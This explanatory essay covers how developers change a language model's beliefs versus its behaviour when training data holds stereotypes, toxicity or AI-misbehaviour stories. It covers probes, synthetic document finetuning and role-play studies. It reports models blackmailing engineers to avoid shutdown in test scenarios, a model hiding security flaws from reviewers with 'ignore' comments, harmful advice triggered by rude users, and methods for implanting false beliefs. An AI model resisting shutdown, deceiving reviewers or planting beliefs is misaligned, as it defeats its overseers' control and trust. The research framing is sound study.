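# Changing what an AI model believes and changing what it does when its training data contains objectionable patterns

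## What are objectionable patterns in training data, and where can a developer intervene?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing an enormous collection of existing text, most of which people wrote and posted on the internet. The model picks up grammar, facts and programming languages, but also stereotypes, insults, mistaken generalisations about groups of people, and accurate statistics that it would be unfair to hold against any one person. An objectionable pattern is a regularity in the training data that people do not want a model to assert or act on.

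A developer who finds such a pattern can try to change what the model believes, so that it no longer treats the pattern as true or can no longer represent it. The developer can instead leave the model's beliefs as they are and change what it says and decides. Here, a belief is an internal estimate of what is true that predicts a model's answers and decisions across many prompts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) try to infer roughly this quantity from a model's outputs. Calling it a belief does not imply that the model is conscious.

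### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is given the opening of a document and predicts what comes next, repeating this exercise a vast number of times. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why such a simple exercise teaches so much. A model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, and some grasp of the people arguing to continue an argument on a web forum.

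Learning to predict text can also teach a model prejudice. If the documents call nurses "she" far more often than "he", a model that expects "she" will predict them better, regardless of what the individual nurse is like. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the documents accurately, even when they misrepresent the world.

The model is a network of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The connections between them have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes learning as a long series of corrections in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake, so that it does better. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues documents and does little else reliably.

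Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Marks and Olah's group at Anthropic, which develops Claude, think of a base model as something like an author who can write many characters, and of post-training as the step that selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. To the extent that it holds, much of what an assistant's good and bad conduct draws on is already in the model when pretraining ends.

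### Activations, directions and probes

The weights of a finished model stay fixed while people use it, but its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the text, vary with the text. In Olmo-1B, a small research model, a layer represents each piece of text with 1,024 such numbers. One can picture them as the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions.

Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in this space, a line along which the activations shift as the concept varies. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the standard way to find one. The method starts with two sets of texts that differ in the concept, such as job applications under women's names and under men's names. Averaging the activations over each set gives two points, m₁ and m₂, and the direction is their difference, d =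 m₁ − m₂. The position of a new text's activations along d roughly indicates whether the model associates the text with women or men, and how strongly.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total passes a threshold. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) used 140 sentences to train probes for bias. Half were neutral, such as "The engineer solved the problem efficiently", and half expressed a stereotype, such as "Women are too emotional to be CEOs". *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. It trained a separate probe on each of many components of a model and held back a fifth of the texts to check the probes' accuracy.

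An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but not that the model uses this information, let alone that it treats the stereotype as true. The probe may also be detecting a different feature. In the pair of sentences above, one describes a single engineer and the other makes a sweeping claim about women, so a classifier could tell them apart by detecting claims about groups.

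### Four kinds of pattern

Some objectionable patterns are false generalisations. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that nearly 1.4 million online images and videos present women as younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age gap in the workforce. Language models had learned the same association. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o mini, to write CVs in June 2024, it made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger than those with male names and gave them almost a year less experience. It also scored older applicants' CVs higher, and age helped men more than women. Changing the belief looks attractive in a case like this, because a model that lost the association would be both fairer and more accurate.

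Other patterns are accurate but objectionable to act on. The US Supreme Court dealt with one in the 1978 *Manhart* case (text on FindLaw). The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had calculated that its female employees would live a few years longer on average than its male employees, so it made women pay 14.84% more into the pension fund. Nobody disputed the statistic, and the Court counted longevity among the "real" differences between the sexes, not the "fictional" ones. It still held that the extra charge was unlawful discrimination, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man.

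The judgment still allowed insurers to consider the make-up of a workforce when they estimate what a pension plan will cost. A model without the belief that women live longer on average would misprice the plan, so the natural remedy is to keep the belief and restrict its use.

Toxic or demeaning speech is different again, because an insult is a way of speaking and may make no claim that could be true or false. It is common in raw web text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) automatically classified samples totalling 3 million web pages and labelled 4.1% of those from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, as toxic. The shares were 2.11% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two datasets already filtered by keyword for hateful and sexual terms. Definitions of toxicity differ a good deal, though. Li and colleagues used C4 as their example of clean text and posts from the anonymous forum 4chan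 as their example of toxic text.

A developer may want a model to recognise slurs without using them. A model that moderates a forum has to recognise abuse, including abuse in coded language, and an assistant that cannot recognise an insult may repeat one by accident. A slur contains no belief to correct, so the developer wants to change only the model's habit of using such language.

Finally, training data includes stories about how AI systems behave. Fiction has many bad examples, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips, a common motive in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal.

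*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation for a more serious problem. In fictional test scenarios, models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers think Claude treated such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

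*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) counts technical papers on deceptive AI, as well as fiction, as part of this material. Its blocklist, which also caught neutral writing about AI, flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Stories without AI characters can also influence a model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping other people. In 100 of them, a helper who had just been insulted began to give subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

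These stories differ from the other patterns because they bear on the model's own conduct. "AI assistants deceive their makers" is a claim about a group that includes the model, and training can make it less true of that model. A developer can therefore add clearly fictional stories about well-behaved AI without teaching the model anything false, whereas doing the same for life expectancy would be much harder.

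Real documents can combine these patterns. A hostile post may insult a group and make a false claim about it in the same sentence. Whether a generalisation is true can also depend on the country, the decade and who measured it.

### A model that screens job applications

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applications. The model reads a job description and a CV and answers yes or no on whether to interview the applicant. It has learned from its training data that members of one group succeed in this kind of job less often than others, so it rejects some members of that group whom it would otherwise have invited.

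The example deliberately leaves open whether the pattern is true. It may come from prejudiced writing and have no basis. It may be accurate as an average, perhaps because the group has had fewer chances to train for the work. Or it may match the recorded ratings but not people's actual performance, if "success" meant ratings from managers who marked the group down. In each case, the average isn't enough to determine how a particular applicant would do.

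The set-up follows experiments by Karvonen and Marks, who gave models the role of a screening agent and showed them CVs identical except for names suggesting a different race or gender. If a model invites 50 of 100 applicants under one set of names and 44 of the same 100 under another, the gap of 6 percentage points is due to the names. Deleting the names would not be enough, since a CV contains other clues. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised CVs that mentioned an alumni network at Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students, or at Emory University, which has mostly White ones, and found that the affiliation alone could bias models. The direction of the bias in the running example is an assumption. Where Karvonen and Marks found gaps, the models favoured Black over White applicants and female over male applicants.

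### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can intervene at six main points, listed from those closest to what the model learns to those closest to what it outputs.

1. Selecting data: before pretraining, the developer removes or rewrites documents that carry the pattern, such as posts claiming that the group is bad at the job.
2. Adding data: the developer mixes in documents that teach something else, for instance accurate accounts of how members of the group perform.
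3. Unlearning: the developer trains a finished model further in order to remove particular knowledge from it.
4. Editing activations: while the model reads an application, software shifts its activations along a direction, or removes their component along it, so that group membership has less influence.
5. Preference training: during post-training, the developer rewards answers that treat equally qualified applicants alike.
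6. Instructions: the developer or the employer writes into the prompt that group membership must not affect the decision.

Each entry covers several techniques. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) surveys techniques that act on the data alone, from filtering single tokens (words or fragments of words) to rephrasing unsafe documents as safer ones and marking harmful passages with a special tag. The intervention points also differ in how much time and computing they require and in who has access to them. An employer can rewrite an instruction in minutes but has no control over the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip for each version of a model far smaller than the commercial ones.

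A common way to sort these methods is by the stage at which they act. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), for example, separates measures against bias into those used during training, in post-training and at the time of use. This grouping is practical for engineers, but it does not separate changing what a model believes from changing what it does. Karvonen and Marks come closer to that distinction when they contrast telling a model not to use demographic information with removing its ability to represent that information.

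Developers generally change a model's beliefs by selecting data, adding data and unlearning, and change its actions through preference training and instructions. Editing activations can serve either purpose. A developer might remove the direction for race from a model's activations so that the model stops registering race, which is a change to its beliefs, or push the activations towards politeness to change only how the model speaks. Added data can also affect both beliefs and actions, since a story about a well-behaved AI is both information about AI systems and an example to follow.

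These labels describe the developer's aim, which may differ from the effect. For example, Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude facts about its intended character, using either ordinary documents or conversations in which the assistant stated the same content, and found that the documents taught the facts better. Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from conversations mainly how to use it. Conversations that state a new fact could teach the model that fact, but could also teach it that the assistant makes things up on that subject.

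The hiring model could surprise its developer in the same way. If the developer deletes every document that describes the group as doing badly, the model may still be able to infer this from employment figures left in the data. Rewarding equal treatment might teach the model that the groups perform equally well, or only to answer as if they did. In either case it could invite both groups at the same rate, so someone who saw only its decisions could not tell which it had learned.

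## What is the difference between changing a model's belief and changing its action?

Telling a changed belief from a changed decision requires an account of how beliefs and decisions are related, and Smolin and Wilder offer a simple one. They treat a belief as a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, that represents how probable the model considers a claim. Nobody can observe z directly, but if the model really has a belief, the same z should explain all its answers on the subject.

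For yes-or-no decisions with a stated standard, they connect z to the answer like this:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Pr(a = 1) is the probability that the model answers yes. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0. The threshold τ is how probable the claim has to be before yes becomes the right answer. A doctor might order a cheap blood test at a 5% chance of disease but operate only at 95%. β sets how sharply the decision changes as the belief crosses the threshold. A very large β gives a strict cut-off, and with a β of 0 the belief makes no difference. α is a general lean towards yes or no.

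### Does one number predict a model's answers?

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on three tasks. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 prompts, of which one was for a numerical probability, two were for a rating on a five-step scale, and 13 were for a decision.

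Twelve of the decisions formed four matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. In the second, missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, and in the third, the model could take a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. All three imply the same 20% threshold for anyone who maximises the average payoff.

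The researchers then inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For example, they predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability judgments. For capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were clearly worse for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the strongest models, the predictions were also accurate on a task and a style of prompt that the researchers had left out when fitting the rule.

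Weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes when a decision was worded as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best of them, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a capable model what it believes is therefore often a good way to find out, as long as it answers honestly.

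### The hiring example in numbers

In the hiring example, let z be the model's estimate of the probability that an applicant would succeed in the job, and set α = 0, β = 2 and τ = 0.5. Two people submit identical applications, but the model's estimate is 0.60 for the applicant from group A and 0.50 for the applicant from group B.

With these settings, the odds of an invitation are the square of the ratio of the applicant's odds of success to the odds at the threshold, which are 1. The applicant from group A has odds of success of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so the odds of an invitation are 1.5² = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%. The applicant from group B has odds of success of 1, so the probability of an invitation is 50%.

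A developer could raise z for group B to 0.60, which gives 69% by the same calculation. Or the developer could leave z at 0.50 and lower the threshold for group B to 0.40. The odds are then 1 at z and 0.40/0.60, or two thirds, at the threshold. Their ratio is 1.5 again, so the result is also 69%. The decision depends only on the distance between logit(z) and logit(τ), so interview decisions alone can't show which change the developer made, no matter how many there are. But if someone asks for the group B applicant's chance of success, the first model outputs 60% and the second still outputs 50%.

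The two changes also have different effects when the employer uses the model for something new, such as picking people for a management course with a threshold of 0.60 for everyone. The model with the changed belief has a 50% chance of picking each applicant. The model with the changed action has a 50% chance of picking the applicant from group A and a 31% chance of picking the one from group B. A changed belief affects every decision that draws on it, including decisions the developer never thought about, which is an advantage if the old estimate was wrong and a drawback if it was right.

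The lower threshold also has to apply to group B alone. If the developer lowered it to 0.40 for everyone, group A's rate would rise to 84% and most of the gap would remain. So this remedy works only if the model can identify members of group B.

### Three places to intervene

The estimate of 0.50 depends on the generalisation that members of group B succeed less often than members of group A with the same application, and on the recognition that this applicant belongs to group B. If the model lacked either belief, it would give the two applicants the same estimate. A developer can intervene on either belief or on the decision rule.

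Removing a model's ability to recognise an applicant's group has a different result from correcting its generalisation about the groups. Suppose half the applicants come from each group and the model can no longer tell who belongs to which. Its best estimate for both groups is 0.55, the average of 0.60 and 0.50, and it invites 60% of each group. Group B gains and group A loses, but the generalisation is unchanged.

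| Change | Group A invited | Group B invited | Estimate for the group B applicant | Belief about group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 50% | 50% | Succeeds less often |
| Correct the generalisation | 69% | 69% | 60% | Succeeds as often |
| Remove recognition | 60% | 60% | 55% | Succeeds less often |
| Lower group B's threshold to 0.40 | 69% | 69% | 50% | Succeeds less often |

Selecting data, adding data and unlearning are mainly ways to change the generalisation, as is synthetic document finetuning, in which a developer trains the model on generated documents that take a chosen claim for granted. Concept erasure acts on recognition by transforming the activations so that a given kind of probe can no longer read group membership from them. Deleting names from CVs serves the same purpose without changing the model. Preference training and instructions to disregard group membership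 usually act on the decision rule. Steering, which pushes activations along a direction, can act on any of the three, depending on the direction.

A model can likewise learn the generalisation "AI systems deceive their makers" from stories about AI, but it applies this to itself only if it classifies itself as that sort of AI.

Whether a method changes a model's belief or its action depends partly on how it is used. "Do not hold group membership against anyone" is an instruction about how to decide, but "at this company, both groups do equally well" is evidence about whether a generalisation is true, and a model may accept it for the length of a conversation. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in the prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim.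 Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the first prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

Smith and colleagues also describe ordinary supervised fine-tuning as a way to shape a model's actions, and synthetic documents as a way to shape its beliefs. They warn that a belief inserted this way needs the same checks as any other, because a developer cannot assume it has taken hold.

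### What would count as a belief inside the model?

Smolin and Wilder infer beliefs from outputs alone. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking at the activations as well. One reason is that economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. This is less of a worry given the later finding that strong models handle hypothetical bets consistently. Their other reason, which is closer to the hiring example, is that a model interviewing job candidates could reject someone because of race and give a quite different justification.

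They propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the representation should mostly match the truth on settled questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. Attributing beliefs to a model is partly a way to explain why it does so well, and true beliefs would help explain that. But accuracy is not enough. One early set of probes scored over 80% on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the score fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

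The second criterion, coherence, rules out some of these cases. If a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make little difference. A researcher can check this without knowing the right answers. But other properties are coherent too, such as being believed by most Westerners.

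Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, so that a probe developed on geography also works on arithmetic or on what makes people good at their jobs. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. In work by Marks and Tegmark, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated.

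Finally, the model has to use the representation. Suppose it recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its activations so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the representation guided its advice.

A model can meet the accuracy criterion and still believe something false about group B, because the criterion covers only settled questions. To read that belief, a developer would have to develop a probe on settled facts and then trust it on a contested question. This makes uniformity especially important for objectionable patterns, and it is also the criterion that Herrmann and Levinstein most expect current probes to have trouble meeting.

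### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" make language models seem more human than they are. Shanahan argued that a bare language model only predicts which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people still keep track of the truth about many things because it helps them do that. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake the "redescription fallacy" and also point out that post-training rewards models for more than prediction.

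Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a subtler objection in *Are Language Models Rational?* They grant that models represent the world but doubt that all such representations are beliefs. Falsity alone makes a belief defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. An internal state in a base model is not defective if it helps to predict the text, even if it is false. On this view, a base model that predicts "she" for a nurse is not making a mistake, because its prediction about the documents is right.

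Hofweber and colleagues think that such states can become beliefs if post-training rewards truthfulness, though they admit that human raters can reward only what the raters believe is true. Training on texts chosen for their truth might also turn these states into beliefs. If so, a developer who filters out falsehoods before pretraining also helps the model to have beliefs at all.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. Slightly changing a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes a model seem more like an actor moving between roles than someone with a view of the world. Smith and colleagues agree that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and add that models readily play along with situations described to them.

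*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's activations can represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Representations of general knowledge mostly stayed the same, while those of information relevant to the conversation changed. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A correction that works in a hiring model's first reply might therefore fail after a long discussion of the applicant.

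Interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts and explains its behaviour well enough. Dispositionalists, who identify beliefs with tendencies to behave in certain ways, apply much the same test. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), what matters on both views is how the system is disposed to act across a range of situations. On these views, calling a model's beliefs "mere dispositions" is no objection, because a belief is a disposition of the right kind. How wide the range is remains an open question, though Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that it is fairly wide for strong models and much narrower for weak ones.

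Interpretationists still have to say who holds the belief when the same model behaves differently in two conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may be a separate agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it does not believe. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the first kind of answer. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a conversation thread, setting aside whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, also take seriously the idea that the mind, if there is one, belongs to a persona.

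Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a belief comes from the conversation. They had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written, but answers given after one piece still helped to predict answers given after another. Beliefs in this sense depend partly on the weights and partly on the conversation. Retraining changes the starting point for every conversation, while an instruction affects only one. Because a model's estimate can change each time it reasons about a case, a developer who checks a belief with a single prompt gets only one sample of it.

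Beliefs are also hard to identify without knowing what the model wants. Smith and colleagues note that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. A dog that runs to the kitchen probably wants food and believes there is some there. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. The hiring example has the same problem, since a low estimate with a low threshold produces the same invitations as a high estimate with a high one. In a plain conversation, the model takes no separate action to compare with its words. Coding agents provide more evidence, because they make plans, run tests and try again when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find this striking but not decisive, since an agent's goals come from the user's prompt and nothing carries over between sessions.

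Representationalists hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents the claim and plays the right part in producing behaviour, so successful prediction alone is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria test for something close to this. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A developer can use z to predict how the hiring model will behave on the management course without settling that dispute.

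Prediction is harder when training has taught a model to avoid saying certain things. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a belief by asking the model whether a claim is true, then dividing its probability of answering yes by its probability of answering either yes or no. They caution that this fails for a model that can lie. Smolin and Wilder's method also relies on the model's stated probability, which it uses to fix the scale of z, but their tasks give a model little obvious reason to misreport that probability. A hiring model may have a reason if its developer has penalised unflattering statements about group B, and its answer of 60% would be weak evidence of its actual estimate.

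## How can one tell whether a belief changed or only the words?

If a model may have a reason to misreport its beliefs, a developer can look for evidence beyond its statements. A truth probe, trained on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, may detect an estimate that the model does not state. The developer can also examine behaviour that the training did not target, such as how the model uses a claim in a calculation or whether it gives up the claim in an argument.

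### How a truth probe works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained a simple truth probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They recorded the activations in one of the model's middle layers as it read 200 pairs of English and Spanish translations, one correct and one incorrect in each pair. They then subtracted the average activation for the incorrect translations from the average for the correct ones to get the truth direction, θ.

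The probe scores a new statement by taking a weighted sum of its activations x, s = θ · x, where θ contains the weights. A score above some cut-off counts as "true". Logistic regression, another common method, also uses a weighted sum, but it finds the weights by adjusting them until the probe classifies the training examples well.

The next step is to test the probe on statements of a different kind. The translation probe averaged 95% accuracy on statements about the locations of cities and about which of two numbers is larger. A probe that had only learned to spot bad Spanish would have failed this test.

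Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so researchers can rescale them with statements whose truth is not in doubt:

r = (s − s_F) / (s_T − s_F)

Here s_F is the average score of known falsehoods and s_T that of known truths, so a typical falsehood has an r of 0 and a typical truth an r of 1. Suppose these averages are −4 and 6 in the hiring model, and the statement "members of group B succeed in this job as often as members of group A" scores −3. Then r is 0.1. If the statement scores 5 after training and the averages are unchanged, r has risen to 0.9, which is some evidence of a new belief. If the model now asserts the statement but r is still 0.1, the training has probably changed only its words. An r of 0.5 means that the activations lie halfway between those of typical truths and typical falsehoods, not that the model gives the statement a 50% chance of being true.

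### What a probe may track instead of belief

A probe trained to tell true sentences from false ones might instead measure how likely a sentence is to appear in print, since people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Peru". Such a probe would be useless for stereotypes, because many people write them down and it would score them as true even if the model had learned they were false.

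*Still no lie detector for language models* tested two early methods of reading beliefs from activations and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. It also argued that the methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested newer probes against the four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed and got better results. In large models, the probes were highly sensitive to truth, and steering along their directions reliably changed what the models did next, so the models were using these representations. Training the probes on varied data also produced directions that worked across subjects, which Herrmann and Levinstein had expected to be difficult. The results were especially good for single attention heads, the components that carry information from one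 part of a text to another.

However, coherence was only moderate, so a probe on the hiring model might sometimes classify a claim about group B and its denial the same way.

### Implanting a belief on purpose

Researchers can check whether a test of belief works by trying it on a model whose beliefs have been deliberately changed. Wang and colleagues developed synthetic document finetuning partly for this kind of research. Their standard example is the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

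The researchers start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and summarise it in a list of key facts. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, plans particular documents of each type, writes them, and revises them to make them more realistic and consistent. This produces about 40,000 documents. The researchers train the target model to predict their text, as in pretraining, so it is never trained to answer questions about cakes.

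Wang and colleagues then measured belief with four kinds of question. Two were multiple-choice, one was open-ended, and the most demanding gave the model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. The trained models accepted a wide range of false claims, but they often rejected the most implausible ones on this last kind of question. For example, one model had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but picked the correct law when it saw the two descriptions together.

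A model can act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to hide security flaws in code and implanted the belief that human reviewers always skip code marked "ignore". The model sometimes used "ignore" comments to hide them, although it almost always judged the claim false when it compared the two descriptions.

### How deep does an implanted belief go?

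*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) turned these checks into a measure of "belief depth". A belief is deep if the model uses it in inferences far removed from it, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as ordinary knowledge.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The facts fell into four classes, from most to least plausible. The first was events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The second was false versions of slightly earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The third was technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The fourth was egregious errors, such as gravity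 weakening with the cube of distance.

The researchers compared prompting, mechanistic editing and synthetic document finetuning. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which makes a small, targeted change to the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. For finetuning, they mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages into the synthetic documents so that the model would not keep bringing up the implanted fact.

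Researchers tested distant inferences with tasks that depended on the fact without stating it. A model with the false belief about cakes had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except that egregiously false facts often failed to carry over into practical work such as writing code. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, as it could implant one aspect of a story but not a coherent whole.

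The researchers challenged each model's belief in the implanted fact in three ways: they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, unless it was egregious, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Extra time to think also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, changed its position in the middle of its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

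For the third test, Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe trained on general knowledge. Whether a falsehood had been implanted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, unless the falsehood was egregious. The probe therefore could not distinguish the prompted models, which soon gave in when challenged, from the ones that held firm, a serious weakness in a test meant to tell a changed belief from changed words.

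So they built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, including those with implanted falsehoods, and tested it on the one left out. If implanted falsehoods shared a distinctive pattern in the model's activations, this probe could learn it. They implanted true facts as well to keep the probe from simply detecting which subjects the synthetic documents had covered.

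The stricter probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, whichever method implanted them. It missed only some of the most plausible falsehoods implanted with synthetic documents: all of those about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The probe found no single direction that separated these from real knowledge.

The probe's ability to pick out a falsehood this way does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues examined what the probe was using and found some features that respond to hypothetical situations and others that respond to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have been detecting their style rather than any doubt about their content.

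These results are fairly encouraging for someone who wants to correct a false generalisation, because plausible claims were implanted most successfully, and "Both groups do equally well in this job" is plausible. But Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, whereas a stereotype usually consists of many associations across occupations and situations. They do not claim that their results extend to such belief systems.

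### Models that play a part

Role-play is a useful test case because it changes a model's words but may not change its beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five of them general types. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that people of the period believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

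They created the characters in several ways. The simplest was a prompt. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, starts from a written description of the character's voice and outlook. The model is trained first to prefer answers that fit this description, then on passages in which the character reflects on itself.

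They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Training a model on bad medical advice, for instance, can make it endorse the perpetrators of historical atrocities.

The researchers measured how far each kind of training moved the rescaled probe score of falsehoods towards 1, where 0 is a typical falsehood and 1 a typical truth. They also inserted a false claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a further question.

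| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model played its characters very convincingly and identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Yet when challenged, it usually withdrew false beliefs from the character's time, often without dropping the role. It was not simply giving in to every objection, because it defended statements that were both true and accepted in the character's time 65% of the time. A developer who judged this model by its fluent answers would greatly overestimate how much its beliefs had changed.

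Emergent misalignment seems to change beliefs more deeply. The model defended its false claims more often than ordinary true ones, which it defended only 35% of the time. Yet only 6% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, so ordinary conversation would have revealed little of the change. The figures in the table are not perfectly comparable. The shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, whereas the 56% covers 13 categories, including neutral ones. In some categories, behaviour changed strongly but the probe's readings changed little.

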